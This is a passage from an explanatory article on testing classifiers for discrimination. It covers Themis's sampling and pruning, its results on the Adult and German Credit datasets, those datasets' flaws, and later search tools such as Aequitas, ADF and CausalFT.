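The square root estimates how much the share would vary from one random sample to another. The multiplier z comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, and is about 2.576 for 99% confidence. Rearranging the formula gives the sample size:

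r > z² · p(1 − p) / (error bound)²

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half. For 99% confidence and a bound of 0.05, the right-hand side is then 663.5, so Themis never needs more than 664 applicants for one rate. It can stop sooner if the share is closer to 0 or 1:

| Share of flips in the sample | Applicants needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 664 |
| 20% | 425 |
| 10% | 239 |
| 5% | 127 |
| 2% | 53 |
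| 0% | The minimum sample |

The group score needs a separate sample for each group, so a test of four races could take 4 × 664 = 2,656 applicants. Halving the error bound quadruples the sample. With a bound of 0.01, estimating a single rate near 50% takes about 16,600 applicants.

### Zero flips and early stops

The last row of the table is a problem because when Themis has found no flips, p is 0 and so is the calculated error, whatever the sample size. Themis then stops at the first check, after a minimum number of applicants, and reports a score of 0. If every applicant has flipped, the calculated error is also 0, and Themis stops at the same check with a score of 1.

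Suppose the minimum is 100 tests and the program would flip the decision for 3% of all applicants. The chance of seeing no flip in 100 tests is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If 100 tests show no flips, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence, or about 4.5% at 99%. That is within the bound for a user who asked for 0.05. A user who asked for 0.01 would get the same 100 tests, although ruling out a rate of 1% with 99% confidence takes 459 tests without a flip.

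Statisticians call an estimate plus or minus this kind of error a Wald interval. Yaacoub, Moustakides and Mei (2017) note in *Optimal Stopping for Interval Estimation in Bernoulli Trials* that it behaves poorly when r · p(1 − p) is small. This is a problem for a fairness test because a program that rarely discriminates has a p close to 0.

The timing of the checks makes the problem worse, because the formula assumes a sample size fixed in advance. Once Themis has passed the minimum sample, it checks the error after every applicant and stops the first time the error is small enough. An unlucky sample with too few flips makes the calculated error smaller, so the run ends before later applicants can correct the estimate. In *Exact Methods for Multistage Estimation of a Binomial Proportion*, Chen and Chen (2013) criticise an earlier statistician for the same reasoning, calling it a "fundamental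 flaw" to stop when an ordinary interval is narrow enough and still claim the confidence level of a fixed sample.

This matters more when the minimum sample is small. If the true rate is 10% and Themis first checks after ten applicants, 35% of runs will have found no flips by then (0.9¹⁰). Those runs end with a score of 0, which is 10 points too low, even though the user asked for an error below 5 points in 99% of runs. With a minimum of 100, the chance of such a result is less than one in 30,000.

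For a fast program, the easiest remedy is to choose 664 applicants in advance and test them all. If runs are slow, Chen and Chen offer stopping rules that a tester can tune until the confidence level holds for every possible rate. With 99% confidence and a bound of 0.05, one of these rules, untuned, would stop after 119 applicants if none flipped, but would need up to 922 if about half did. Yaacoub and colleagues minimise the average sample size, but the tester has to assume beforehand which rates are likely.

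A bank that tests its program every month has a similar problem, because each additional test increases the chance of a false alarm. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents methods that allow continuous monitoring, even if the model or its population of users changes. In these methods, an imaginary gambler bets against the claim that the model is fair. If the claim is true, the gambler cannot expect to make money, so large winnings are evidence that the model is unfair.

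### Errors in a gap

The error bound applies to each approval rate, but the group score is the difference between two of them. If green and purple applicants both have a true rate of 60%, Themis could estimate 65% for one and 55% for the other. Both estimates are within 5 points of the truth, but the score is 10 points instead of 0. A real gap of 10 points could be scored as 0 in the same way.

The two errors often partly cancel, so the typical error of a gap is about 1.4 times that of a single rate, not twice. But a user who wants a guarantee that the measured gap is within 5 points of the true one has to set the bound at 0.025, which raises the maximum sample from 664 to 2,654 applicants per group.

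Confidence that every group's estimate is within the error bound also falls as the number of groups grows. Four races and three income brackets make twelve groups. Each group's estimate has a 1% chance of an error above the bound, so the chance that at least one of the twelve does could be as high as 12%. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the permitted 1% by the number of groups, which here raises the largest sample to about 1,120 per group. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) notes that earlier work on continuous audits used this correction to test several groups at once.

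The group score, which is the highest estimated approval rate minus the lowest, tends to be too large even when each estimate is reasonable. The highest estimate is likely to come from a group whose sample happened to contain too many approvals, and the lowest from a group whose sample contained too few. If a program approves exactly half of every group and Themis tests 664 applicants in each, the true score is 0, but the average measured score would be about 4 points with 4 groups, 6 points with 12 and 10 points with 100.

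Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show the same effect with simulated data. They split about 5,000 people into equal groups, varying the number of groups from 5 to 150, and simulated a model's performance for each group 1,000 times. All six measures they tried, including the highest-minus-lowest gap, overstated the true differences. The error grew with the number of groups because each group had fewer people.

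Themis can reduce this error by making up more applicants, but a bank that scores a list of real customers can't do this. Lum and colleagues mention that in a standard census dataset of 48,842 people, many groups defined by race and ten-year age band contain only one person. Any program that approves some people and rejects others is likely to have a group score of 100 points on such a list, because the approval rate of a one-person group can only be 0% or 100%.

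They recommend measuring the variance of the groups' rates and subtracting the part that sampling error would produce anyway:

corrected variance = variance of the observed rates − average of pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ

Here pₖ is the observed rate in group k and nₖ is the number of people in it. A further correction gives an uncertainty range for the result. On the census data, the uncorrected method showed a clear difference between races, and between age groups, in how often a model recognised people with high incomes. After correction, the range included zero. This measure is less intuitive than a gap in percentage points, but it is better suited to tests with dozens of small groups.

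### Why Themis can skip sets of attributes

The toy loan program's seven inputs form 127 possible sets of attributes to check for discrimination, and twenty inputs would form 1,048,575. Themis can skip many of these sets because adding an attribute to a set never lowers its group or causal discrimination score.

Testing age as well as race cannot lower the group score, because each racial group's approval rate is an average of the rates of the smaller groups within it. It cannot lower the causal score either. If changing an applicant's race can flip the decision, the tester can still change race and keep age the same, so every applicant who counted before still counts, and others may be added.

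So once Themis has found a set with a score above the threshold, it knows that every larger set containing it is above the threshold too. It starts with single attributes and works upwards:

```
found = empty list
for size = 1 up to the number of attributes:
    for each set of that size:
        if it contains a set in found, skip it
        otherwise measure its score
        if the score is above the threshold, add the set to found
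return found
```

Computer scientists call this pruning. Here is what it does for the toy loan program, assuming exact scores and equally common income brackets:

| Score | Threshold | Sets reported | Sets measured | Sets skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 60% | {race}, {income} | 33 | 94 |
| Causal | 75% | {income} | 64 | 63 |
| Group | 20% | {income} | 64 | 63 |
| Group | 60% | {race, income} | 96 | 31 |

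In the top row, race has a causal score of 66.7% and income has one of 100%, so Themis skips every larger set that contains either. It measures only race, income and the 31 sets made up of the other five attributes. At a threshold of 75%, race's score is too low for pruning, so Themis also has to measure the sets that combine race with name, age or any other attribute except income.

Leaving out the larger sets also makes the report more useful. The set of all seven attributes scores 100% for any program that approves at least one applicant and rejects at least one, because changing every attribute can turn any applicant into any other. A high score for a large set is therefore not very informative unless all of its smaller subsets have low scores.

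When Themis measures both scores, it can also skip the causal test for any set whose group score is above the threshold, because the group score cannot exceed the causal score if Themis counts all possible inputs equally.

These proofs concern exact scores, but Themis uses estimates. Suppose the threshold is 65% and Themis estimates the causal score for race at 63% instead of the true 66.7%. It will then test race with age, race with savings and so on. One of these estimates will probably exceed 65%, and Themis will report that pair, although age and savings have no effect on the decision. A tester should therefore check for scores just below the threshold before attributing discrimination to a combination.

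### How much pruning saves

Galhotra and colleagues measured how much pruning reduces the work by searching, with and without it, for all sets with a score of at least 75%, at 99% confidence and with an error bound of 0.05. They ran the searches on classifiers trained on census or credit data, and list the results for sixteen of them.

| Reduction in the number of tests | Group score | Causal score |
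|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2,849 times | 148 times |
| Geometric mean | 151 times | 26.4 times |
| Largest | 13,282 times | 735 times |
| Smallest | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |

The arithmetic mean is misleading because a few very large reductions dominate it. Pruning reduced the number of group tests by factors of about 5,000 to 13,300 for five of the sixteen classifiers, and by less than the mean factor of 2,849 for the other eleven. For five of those eleven, it reduced the group tests by a factor of less than 6 and the causal tests by a factor of less than 3. In one of these cases, the number of group tests fell only from 7.7 million to 6.6 million. The geometric mean, which is the sixteenth root of the product of the factors, better indicates what a user can expect.

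Savings vary this much because Themis can start pruning only after it finds a set above the threshold. It can skip most of the search if single attributes exceed the threshold, but has to measure nearly every set first if only large sets do. A program that discriminates more therefore needs less testing. Galhotra and colleagues prove that if one program scores at least as high as another on every set of attributes, Themis can skip at least the same sets for the first program as for the second.

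Lowering the threshold, which has the same effect as raising all the scores, also reduced the number of tests. For one credit classifier, the number fell from 3,413 to 10 when the threshold went from 70% to 60%. For another, it fell from 920 to 10 when the threshold went from 60% to 50%.

This advantage applies to the search as a whole, not to each measurement within it. The stopping rule requires 127 applicants for a causal score of 5% but 664 for a score of 50%, so a user who only wants the score for race may well need more applicants for the more discriminatory program. Each applicant may take fewer runs, though, because Themis stops varying an applicant as soon as it finds a flip.

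Some of the reported counts are hard to reconcile with the published algorithm. The credit data has 20 attributes, and the search has to score each one separately before it can skip anything. For a causal score, even one applicant takes 21 runs, one for the original and one for a change to each attribute, so ten tests would not be enough. The pruned causal search on one credit classifier took 72 tests, which allows fewer than four applicants per attribute on average. A sample that small can meet the stopping rule only if its estimate is exactly 0 or 1. Perhaps Galhotra and colleagues counted tests differently or used a tiny minimum sample. The proof that pruning is sound holds in either case, but the exact savings are less certain.

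### Sorting numbers into bins

Themis accepts only categorical inputs, which have a fixed list of values. For a number such as income, the tester has to define brackets. This is easy for the toy loan program, which takes an income bracket as its input. A real lender's program would probably take an amount in dollars, so the tester would also have to choose an amount to represent each bracket.

That choice can hide discrimination. Suppose a program treats races differently only at incomes between $48,000 and $52,000, and the tester represents three income brackets with $25,000, $75,000 and $150,000. Themis will find no flips, however many applicants it generates. The same can happen with a protected attribute such as age. If the tester represents "40 or under" with 30 and "over 40" with 50, the test will miss a rule that rejects everyone under 25.

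Wide brackets can also cancel out a gap. In the toy program, race has opposite effects in the lowest and middle brackets. If a tester merges them and samples incomes evenly across both, the program approves half of the green applicants and half of the purple ones. The group score for race and income together falls from 100 points to 50, which reflects only the difference between the merged bracket and the top one.

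Bins can also create false flips. To avoid the problem of representative values, a tester might draw a random income from the bin each time the program runs. Suppose a bin covers $40,000 to $60,000 and the lender approves everyone above $50,000. The green version of an applicant might get an income of $47,000 and the purple version $54,000. The decision flips because of income, but Themis counts it as a flip for race. To prevent this, the tester has to draw the exact income once per applicant and use it for every version.

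When the program's cut-offs are known, it makes sense to put the bin edges there and test amounts just below and just above each one. Otherwise, the tester can repeat the test with different edges and see whether the scores change. Narrower bins everywhere are less attractive for the group score because they create more groups. Four races and ten income brackets, for example, make 40 groups, which could require 26,560 applicants and would raise the highest-minus-lowest score further.

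### The state of the code

The source code of Themis is public, but its last change was in August 2020, according to an index of GitHub projects that last updated its entry in October 2024. At that time, the repository had ten open issues and no tagged releases.

Themis may be hard to get running. In *From Literature to Practice*, Nguyen, de Lima and colleagues (2024) tried 41 fairness-testing tools, allowing two hours for each, about as long as they expected a professional tester to keep trying. They could install and use only five, and Themis was not among them. They give no specific reason for Themis, but the common obstacles were outdated programming languages, conflicts between software packages, broken links and poor instructions. They judged Scikit-fairness the most effective of the five, largely because it was still updated and well documented, although users have to write their own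 program around it.

Mim (2025), in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering*, counted 62 open-source fairness projects and found that developers actively maintained only 20. *Bita* (2025), a paper about a conversational assistant for fairness testing, says that existing tools see limited use and that many require considerable expertise in machine learning.

A tester who needs only a single score may find it easier to write a new test than to repair Themis. The causal test is a loop of a few lines, and the tester can fix the sample size in advance, keep exact incomes constant between versions of an applicant, and turn off the cache for programs that behave randomly. The search takes more work, but it requires only the scoring function and a list of the attribute sets already found.

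## What Themis found in twenty income and credit classifiers

In 2017, Galhotra and colleagues ran Themis on twenty classifiers, twelve of them trained to avoid discrimination by race or gender. Some of the twelve still depended heavily on race or gender, and one classifier not trained this way had a causal score of 98.1% for country of birth and race together. The largest scores are far too big to be sampling errors, but several other scores are hard to interpret, and the 98.1% does not fit the other published figures.

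### The classifiers

Twelve of the classifiers learned from the Adult dataset, which comes from a US census survey, and predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For these, a favourable decision is a prediction of high income, not a loan. The other eight learned from the German Credit dataset of 1,000 borrowers and predict "good" or "bad" credit. The researchers trained each classifier on equal numbers of people with each outcome, using a total of 15,500 people for Adult and 600 for German Credit.

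The classifiers came from eight systems. According to UMass, four of these were standard methods: naive Bayes, a decision tree (which asks a series of questions about a person), logistic regression (which adds up weighted inputs) and a support vector machine (which looks for the best boundary between two classes). The other four try to prevent discrimination:

- The constrained logistic regression has a limit on how closely its results may track the protected attribute.
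- The tree with adjusted splits chooses its questions by how they separate the protected groups as well as by how they separate the outcomes.
- The adjusted naive Bayes classifier learns from data in which its developers balanced the outcomes, flipped some of them and gave the records different weights.
- The tree with adjusted data learns from balanced data in which its developers removed or repeated some records and flipped outcomes close to the tree's decision boundaries.

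Galhotra and colleagues obtained the original code for three of these four. They rewrote the fourth, the tree with adjusted splits, and checked that its results were consistent with the original evaluation.

Each of the four methods produced one Adult classifier meant to be fair on gender and another meant to be fair on race. These are the scores for the Adult data, in percent:

| Classifier | Trained to be fair on | Race, group | Race, causal | Gender, group | Gender, causal |
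|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained logistic regression | Gender | 2.10 | 2.25 | 3.80 | 3.80 |
| Constrained logistic regression | Race | 2.10 | 1.13 | 8.90 | 7.20 |
| Tree with adjusted splits | Gender | 36.55 | 38.40 | 0.52 | 11.27 |
| Tree with adjusted splits | Race | 2.28 | 1.78 | 5.84 | 5.80 |
| Adjusted naive Bayes | Gender | 2.43 | 2.91 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Adjusted naive Bayes | Race | 0.08 | 0.08 | 35.20 | 34.50 |
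| Tree with adjusted data | Gender | 0.21 | 0.26 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Tree with adjusted data | Race | 0.12 | 0.13 | 4.64 | 4.94 |
| Naive Bayes | Neither | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Decision tree | Neither | 0.11 | 0.05 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Logistic regression | Neither | 0.02 | 2.80 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Support vector machine | Neither | <0.01 | 0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 |

The German Credit data does not record race. Classifiers trained on it all had causal discrimination scores below 4% for "gender", but that column does not measure gender.

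### Fair on gender, unfair on race

The tree with adjusted splits gives the best example of flips that cancel out. When trained to be fair on gender, it makes favourable predictions for men and women at almost the same rate, with a gap of 0.52 percentage points. Yet changing only a person's gender flips 11.27% of its predictions. This means about 5.9% of people would get a better prediction as one gender and about 5.4% as the other.

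This tree also has a causal score of 38.40% for race. The adjusted naive Bayes classifier, which was trained to be fair on race, scores 0.08% for race but 34.50% for gender. Angell and colleagues conclude that avoiding discrimination on one attribute may increase it on another. The UMass lecture slides make the stronger claim that training the tree to be fair on gender "made it discriminate against race".

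The table doesn't quite establish that the fairness rule caused the dependence on race. To show that, the researchers would need to train the same tree with and without the rule, preferably on several random samples of the data. The closest comparison available is the ordinary decision tree, which has a race score of 0.05%, but that tree is a different program, taken from a standard library. The 38.40% also comes from the one system that the researchers had to rewrite, so their implementation could account for some of the difference.

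The methods look better when the two versions of each are compared directly. All four had a lower causal score for race when trained to be fair on race than when trained to be fair on gender. Three of the four also had a lower score for gender when trained to be fair on gender. The exception was again the tree with adjusted splits, which scored 11.27% for gender when trained to be fair on gender and 5.80% when trained to be fair on race.

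Galhotra and colleagues also report that the ordinary classifiers typically discriminated less than the ones designed to be fair. The exception was logistic regression, mostly for race. Both fairness-constrained versions had a slightly lower causal score for race than the ordinary version, but on the Adult data their gender scores were 3.80% and 7.20%, compared with less than 0.01% for the ordinary one.

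This comparison somewhat disadvantages the fair classifiers. Their developers wanted to reduce gaps among the real people in the data, and a classifier could do that and still score badly in Themis. If women in the data work fewer paid hours than men, a classifier may have to favour a woman over a man with the same hours to give both groups equal outcomes. Themis generates people whose hours don't depend on gender, so among them the same adjustment produces a gap in women's favour and a higher causal score.

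### How precise the scores are

In about a quarter of the comparisons, the group score is higher than the causal score, which would be impossible if the scores were exact. The largest such gap is 1.7 points, for the constrained logistic regression trained to be fair on race.

Galhotra and colleagues give an error bound of 5 points at 99% confidence for a later search over sets of attributes, but none for this table. They probably used larger samples here than that bound requires. It requires at most 664 people, and the smallest score above zero that 664 people can produce is 0.15%. The table includes scores of 0.05% and 0.01%, and a score of 0.01% requires at least 6,700 people.

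With 6,700 people in each group and rates near 50%, a measured gap would have a standard error of almost one percentage point, so sampling error could plausibly explain an excess of 1.7 points. The search also produced a second estimate of the tree's causal score for race, 36.6% rather than 38.40%. Errors of this size are too small to change the main results, but they make rankings unreliable for classifiers whose scores differ by only a point or two.

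### Attributes with many values

A person counts toward the causal score if changing the attribute to any other value changes the decision. Attributes with more values therefore tend to score higher, and scores for different attributes are not directly comparable. OpenML, a public collection of datasets, lists two values for sex in the Adult data, five for race, seven for marital status and 41 for native country. Country and race together have 205 combinations, so each person has 204 alternatives.

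Suppose every alternative flips 2% of decisions, independently of the others. The chance that none of k alternatives flips a decision is 0.98ᵏ, and the causal score is 1 − 0.98ᵏ:

| Attribute | Alternatives | Causal score |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 1 | 2% |
| Race | 4 | 8% |
| Marital status | 6 | 11% |
| Country | 40 | 55% |
| Country and race | 204 | 98% |

The program in this example is equally sensitive to every change, but the scores range from 2% to 98%. Real flips are not independent, because the decision for a person close to the decision boundary is likely to flip for many alternatives. If the decisions for the same 2% of people flipped every time, all five scores would be 2%. When an attribute with many values has a high score, a tester should therefore also measure how often one randomly chosen alternative flips the decision.

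The number of combinations cannot fully explain the 98.1% that the ordinary decision tree scored for country and race together. Galhotra and colleagues describe that score as "even worse" than the 77.2% that the gender-fair tree with adjusted splits got for gender, marital status and race. They also tested each attribute separately and listed the sensitive ones that scored at least 5%. For the ordinary tree, they list neither country nor race alone, and the main table gives race a score of 0.05%.

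Those figures cannot all be right. Take one invented person and arrange all the versions of that person in a grid, with 41 countries down the side and five races across the top. If the grid contains both outcomes, there are two possibilities:

- Changing the country matters for at least one race. Then at least a fifth of the versions count toward the score for country.
- Changing the country never matters. Then the outcome depends only on race, and every version counts toward the score for race.

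The joint score can therefore be at most the score for race plus five times the score for country. If country is below 5% and race is 0.05%, the joint score cannot be much more than 25%. Even if both separate scores were 5 points too low, the limit would be about 55%. Either the list leaves out a high score for country alone, or at least one of the numbers is wrong. Either way, the 98.1% is poor evidence of racial discrimination.

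The 77.2% is more plausible, because the same tree scored 36.1% for marital status alone and 52.5% for gender and race together. But this joint score also counts people whose outcome changes with marital status or race and never with gender. It therefore doesn't show that the tree looks fair on gender overall while discriminating heavily within smaller groups, as Galhotra and colleagues suggest when they compare it with the tree's 11.2% for gender alone. A lender could discriminate in this way by treating Black and white applicants equally on average but not Black and white Canadians. To find out whether gender matters more within some groups, a tester would have to calculate the gender score separately for each combination of marital status and race.

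### Invented people and research models

All of these scores describe hypothetical people whom Themis generated at random. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) reports 45,222 usable records in the Adult data and about 4.8 billion possible inputs, so at most one possible input in 100,000 matches a person in the data. For German Credit, the proportion is at most one in almost nine million.

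Random inputs can make a score too low as well as too high. For example, the Adult data has a column for capital gains, with 123 values according to OpenML. Most real people have no capital gains, but if Themis picks all the values equally often, nearly every invented person has some. A classifier that treats large gains as a sign of high income might then predict a high income for almost everybody, whatever their race or gender. Its causal score would be near zero, even if race affected its predictions for people without capital gains.

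Something like this may explain the lowest scores in the table. If a classifier made favourable predictions for half of each group, Themis would need separate samples of about 32 million people per group before chance differences typically fell to 0.01 points. Yet five Adult classifiers have gender gaps below that. They may have given nearly everyone the same answer, or the researchers may have reused the same people for both genders. Near-zero scores on random inputs don't justify Galhotra and colleagues' claim that Themis can "verify" that many of the classifiers do not discriminate.

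The classifiers were also research models. EnterpriseTech (2017) reported in August 2017 that Themis had been used only on public systems from the code-sharing site GitHub, not on software from financial institutions or law enforcement. The evaluation shows that several published methods for training fair classifiers can leave or create a strong dependence on race or gender, but it does not estimate how common such dependence is in real lenders' programs.

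### Two old datasets

Galhotra and colleagues call both datasets "well vetted", on the grounds that other researchers had used them. Later work found serious problems with each.

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced the Adult data to the 1994 Current Population Survey. It mainly criticizes the $50,000 income threshold. The median income that year was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Because so few Black people and women in the data are above the threshold, a model can be right about most of them by always predicting a low income. A standard logistic regression was 85% accurate overall but 92.7% accurate for women, whereas models usually do worse on disadvantaged groups.

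To see how much the income cut-off matters, Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with people's actual incomes and varied the cut-off from $6,000 to $70,000. Both the accuracy of the models and the gaps between groups changed substantially. Closing the gap in favourable predictions reduced accuracy much more with a cut-off near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. A method that loses little accuracy on the Adult data might therefore lose much more on the same people with a different cut-off.

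German Credit has a more basic problem, which is that nobody can recover the borrowers' sex from it. The data records sex and marital status in one column, and one code covers single men as well as women who are married, separated or divorced. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data used in fairness research, explains that the original documentation misdescribed these codes. The data also contains no rejected applicants, because it covers only people who received loans from a bank in southern Germany from 1973 to 1975.

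All eight German Credit scores in the 2017 evaluation are for this column. Galhotra and colleagues knew that it included marital status and called it gender for simplicity, but the error in its codes became known later. The scores still measure whether the classifiers depend on the column, even though it is not a column for gender. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) is a corrected version of the data and warns of "severe errors" in the coding of the widely used version.

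Researchers have kept using both datasets. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found Adult in 48 studies and German Credit in 37, more than any other dataset. One reason is that using the same data makes it easier to compare a new method with older ones. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* adds that early, influential papers made the datasets famous, which gave later researchers an incentive to use them.

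Better data exists, at least for income. Ding and colleagues released a replacement for the Adult data built from US census surveys, with more than 1.6 million people in its 2018 income task and a choice of income thresholds. Some researchers now use both datasets. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026), for example, uses Adult and a sample of 50,000 people in the newer data from California, Texas and New York. But *FairRF* (2026), a study of methods for making software fairer, uses Adult and German Credit without the replacement, and *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) still takes sex as the protected attribute in German Credit.

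*FairLint-DL* (2026), a paper about a tool that checks models for bias inside a code editor, tested a German Credit model on 200 people. It flagged all of them as cases of individual discrimination by age and sex, although the ratio between the groups' rates of favourable outcomes was 0.94, well above the 0.8 that the 80% rule requires. Themis found the same kind of disagreement between individual and group results in 2017, but the sex part of the FairLint-DL test again depends on a column that does not record anyone's sex.

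## Searching learned models for discriminatory cases

Themis can estimate how often a model's decisions depend on race, but it finds few examples when the dependence is rare. Developers want many examples, partly to retrain the model on them, so since 2018 researchers have built tools that search for discriminatory instances, which are inputs whose decision changes when only their protected attributes change. These tools find far more cases than random testing, but the number they find doesn't reliably indicate how many people a model would treat differently.

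### A narrow band beside the approval line

Suppose a bank's model gives each applicant a score and approves anyone who scores at least 5:

score = 0.5 × income + 0.1 × savings + 0.05 × years in job + 0.3 if the applicant is green

Income is in tens of thousands of dollars and savings are in thousands. Being green adds 0.3, so race decides the outcome only for applicants whose other points come to at least 4.7 but less than 5. The model rejects both versions of an applicant below that band and approves both versions above it. If applicants' other points are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the band contains 3% of them. A tester who picks applicants at random would need to test about 33,000 to find 1,000 discriminatory instances.

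Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, measured this problem on six classifiers that predict income from US census data, with gender as the protected attribute. Random tests found a discriminatory instance in 8.3% of attempts on a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but in only 0.18% on a support vector machine. At 0.18%, finding the first instance takes only about 560 attempts on average, but collecting 10,000 instances took two hours.

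### From one case to its neighbours

Udeshi and colleagues built Aequitas, a tool that searches in two phases. In the global phase, it tests random people much as Themis does, and saves those whose decision changes. In the local phase, it slightly changes each saved person's unprotected attributes and tests the result. Most models give similar outputs for similar inputs, so an input close to a discriminatory one is likely to be discriminatory too.

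For the bank's model, suppose the global phase finds an applicant with an income of $80,000, savings of $6,000 and four years in the same job. The local phase could then try these changes:

| Change | Score if purple | Score if green | Does race change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 5.10 | Yes |
| One more year in the job | 4.85 | 5.15 | Yes |
| $1,000 more in savings | 4.90 | 5.20 | Yes |
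| $10,000 more income | 5.30 | 5.60 | No, both get a loan |
| $10,000 less income | 4.30 | 4.60 | No, neither gets a loan |

Two of the four changes produce a new discriminatory instance, compared with 3 in 100 random applicants. The income changes fail because each moves the score by 0.5, and the band is only 0.3 wide. The most elaborate version of Aequitas, called "fully directed", can learn this as it goes along:

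```
for each discriminatory instance from the global phase:
    repeat a fixed number of times:
        pick an unprotected attribute and a direction, up or down
        change the attribute by one step
        if changing the protected attribute now changes the decision:
            save this person
        adjust the chances of picking this attribute and direction
```

At first, Aequitas picks every attribute equally often. After each success, it becomes slightly more likely to pick the same attribute again, and it learns whether raising or lowering that attribute works better. Each step starts from the latest version of the person, even if that version did not reveal discrimination, so the search can leave the band of discriminatory cases and return to it.

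The improvement was largest on a support vector machine designed to be fair. Random tests succeeded 3.5% of the time on this classifier. Searching near known cases with random steps raised the success rate to 39%, and the fully directed search raised it to 70%. Most of the benefit over random testing therefore came simply from searching near known cases. On the ordinary support vector machine, even the fully directed search succeeded in only 1.2% of its tests.

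Aequitas needs only a model's outputs, not its source code. Later researchers kept its two phases, global and local search, but replaced parts of them. According to *Search-Based Fairness Testing* (2023), CGFT replaces the random global search with systematic combinations of values, and KOSEI changes attributes in sequence during the local search instead of choosing them at random.

### Solvers, gradients and genetic search

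Aggarwal and colleagues published a different method, called symbolic generation, in 2019. It approximates the model's behaviour near one applicant with a small decision tree, which might place that applicant under "income above $70,000 and savings below $10,000". It then reverses one of these conditions and uses a constraint solver to produce an applicant who meets the new list, for example one with the same income but savings of at least $10,000. Repeating this reaches parts of the input space that random sampling could miss. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes the key idea as using the approximation to help identify whether protected attributes are among the factors behind a decision.

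The method is weaker on neural networks because a small tree may approximate a complex network badly and the solver is slow. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) instead uses gradients, which measure how much a network's output would change if each input changed slightly. Its tool, ADF, can calculate gradients quickly but needs access to the network's internal weights.

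ADF starts its global phase with a real record from the dataset. If changing the protected attribute doesn't change the decision, ADF picks the altered version whose output differs most from the original's. It then changes both versions in the same way, moving each unprotected attribute by one step if the two versions' gradients point in the same direction for that attribute. This is meant to push one version across the decision boundary but not the other. ADF stops working on a record after ten rounds.

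In the local phase, ADF instead favours attributes that hardly affect the output, so that the two versions still get different decisions. It picks each attribute with a probability inversely proportional to the size of its gradient. In the bank's model, it would pick years in job 62.5% of the time, savings 31% and income 6%. ADF recalculates these probabilities for each applicant, whereas Aequitas learns one set for all applicants. Recalculating them is useful in a neural network, where the effect of income can depend on the applicant's other attributes.

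Across six pairings of a dataset with a protected attribute, ADF found on average 25 times as many discriminatory instances as Aequitas. Much of this advantage comes from the experiment's rules, which gave each tool 1,000 local tests for every instance it had already found. For gender in the census data, ADF found instances from 334 of its 1,000 starting points and Aequitas from 37, so ADF got about nine times as many local tests. ADF ended with 47,644 instances, about 16 times Aequitas's 2,930. But discriminatory instances made up 18.4% of the distinct people ADF tested and 9.1% of those Aequitas tested, so ADF's tests were only about twice as likely to succeed.

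ADF and symbolic generation each ran for 500 seconds, and ADF found 6.5 times as many discriminatory instances. Their success rates were almost the same, at 42.8% and 41.5%, so ADF's advantage was speed. Zhang and colleagues had to write their own version of symbolic generation because its code was not public, and the original might have been faster.

Two later methods are EIDIG, which also uses gradients, and ExpGA. Chen and colleagues explain in their survey that ExpGA uses a genetic algorithm for its local phase. Genetic algorithms treat candidates like a breeding population, combining the attributes of promising ones, adding random changes and keeping the best results. Du and Chen compared six methods, giving each 10,000 tests. These are the results for gender on a five-layer neural network trained on the Adult data:

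| Method | Needs the model's internals | Discriminatory instances in 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| NeuronFair | Yes | 3,250 |
| EIDIG | Yes | 3,080 |
| ADF | Yes | 2,720 |
| ExpGA | No | 2,670 |
| BREAM | No | 2,500 |
| Symbolic generation | No | 2,260 |

Access to a model's internals helped, but not greatly. On a logistic regression, for which Du and Chen adapted the gradient methods, EIDIG found 1,820 instances and ExpGA found 1,810. A bank can use any of these methods on a network it built itself, but an outside auditor, or a bank that buys its credit scores from another company, would usually have to use one that needs only outputs.

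### Attributes that interact with the protected one

The methods above mostly treat every unprotected attribute as equally relevant to the protected one. Du and Chen noticed that in the Adult data, age interacts strongly with marital status in a network's predictions and much less with education. Their framework, CausalFT, uses this kind of relationship to guide any of the six methods:

1. It builds a causal graph from the training data, which is a diagram of which attributes influence which. It then picks the unprotected attribute that the protected one affects most strongly and directly. For age, this is marital status.
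2. During the search, it lets the two versions of a person differ in both attributes, and it keeps both fixed while it changes the rest.
3. At the end, it looks for real records that differ from the people it found only in the protected attribute. It counts a person as a discriminatory instance only if such a partner exists and gets a different prediction.

Du and Chen tested CausalFT on eight datasets with two or three protected attributes each, using four models, six search methods and three measures of success. It gave better results in 1,209 of the 1,296 comparisons (93%). Picking the second attribute by correlation instead gave worse results than CausalFT in 64% of comparisons and about the same in 34%. The extra running time was at most about 270 seconds.

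The gains were often small. For gender in the Adult data, CausalFT raised ADF's count on the five-layer network from 2,720 to 2,840 and symbolic generation's from 2,260 to 2,480, but lowered ExpGA's from 2,670 to 2,490. The 1,296 comparisons also overlap, because they include three measures of each search.

At least some of the counts are hard to reconcile with the third step. Du and Chen hold back 30% of each dataset for testing, which is 300 records for German Credit, and every pair must include one of them. If gender has two values, each record has only one possible partner, so at most 600 people could qualify. But Du and Chen report about 3,310 for NeuronFair with CausalFT. They may have applied this step less strictly than they describe.

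### How much the output changes

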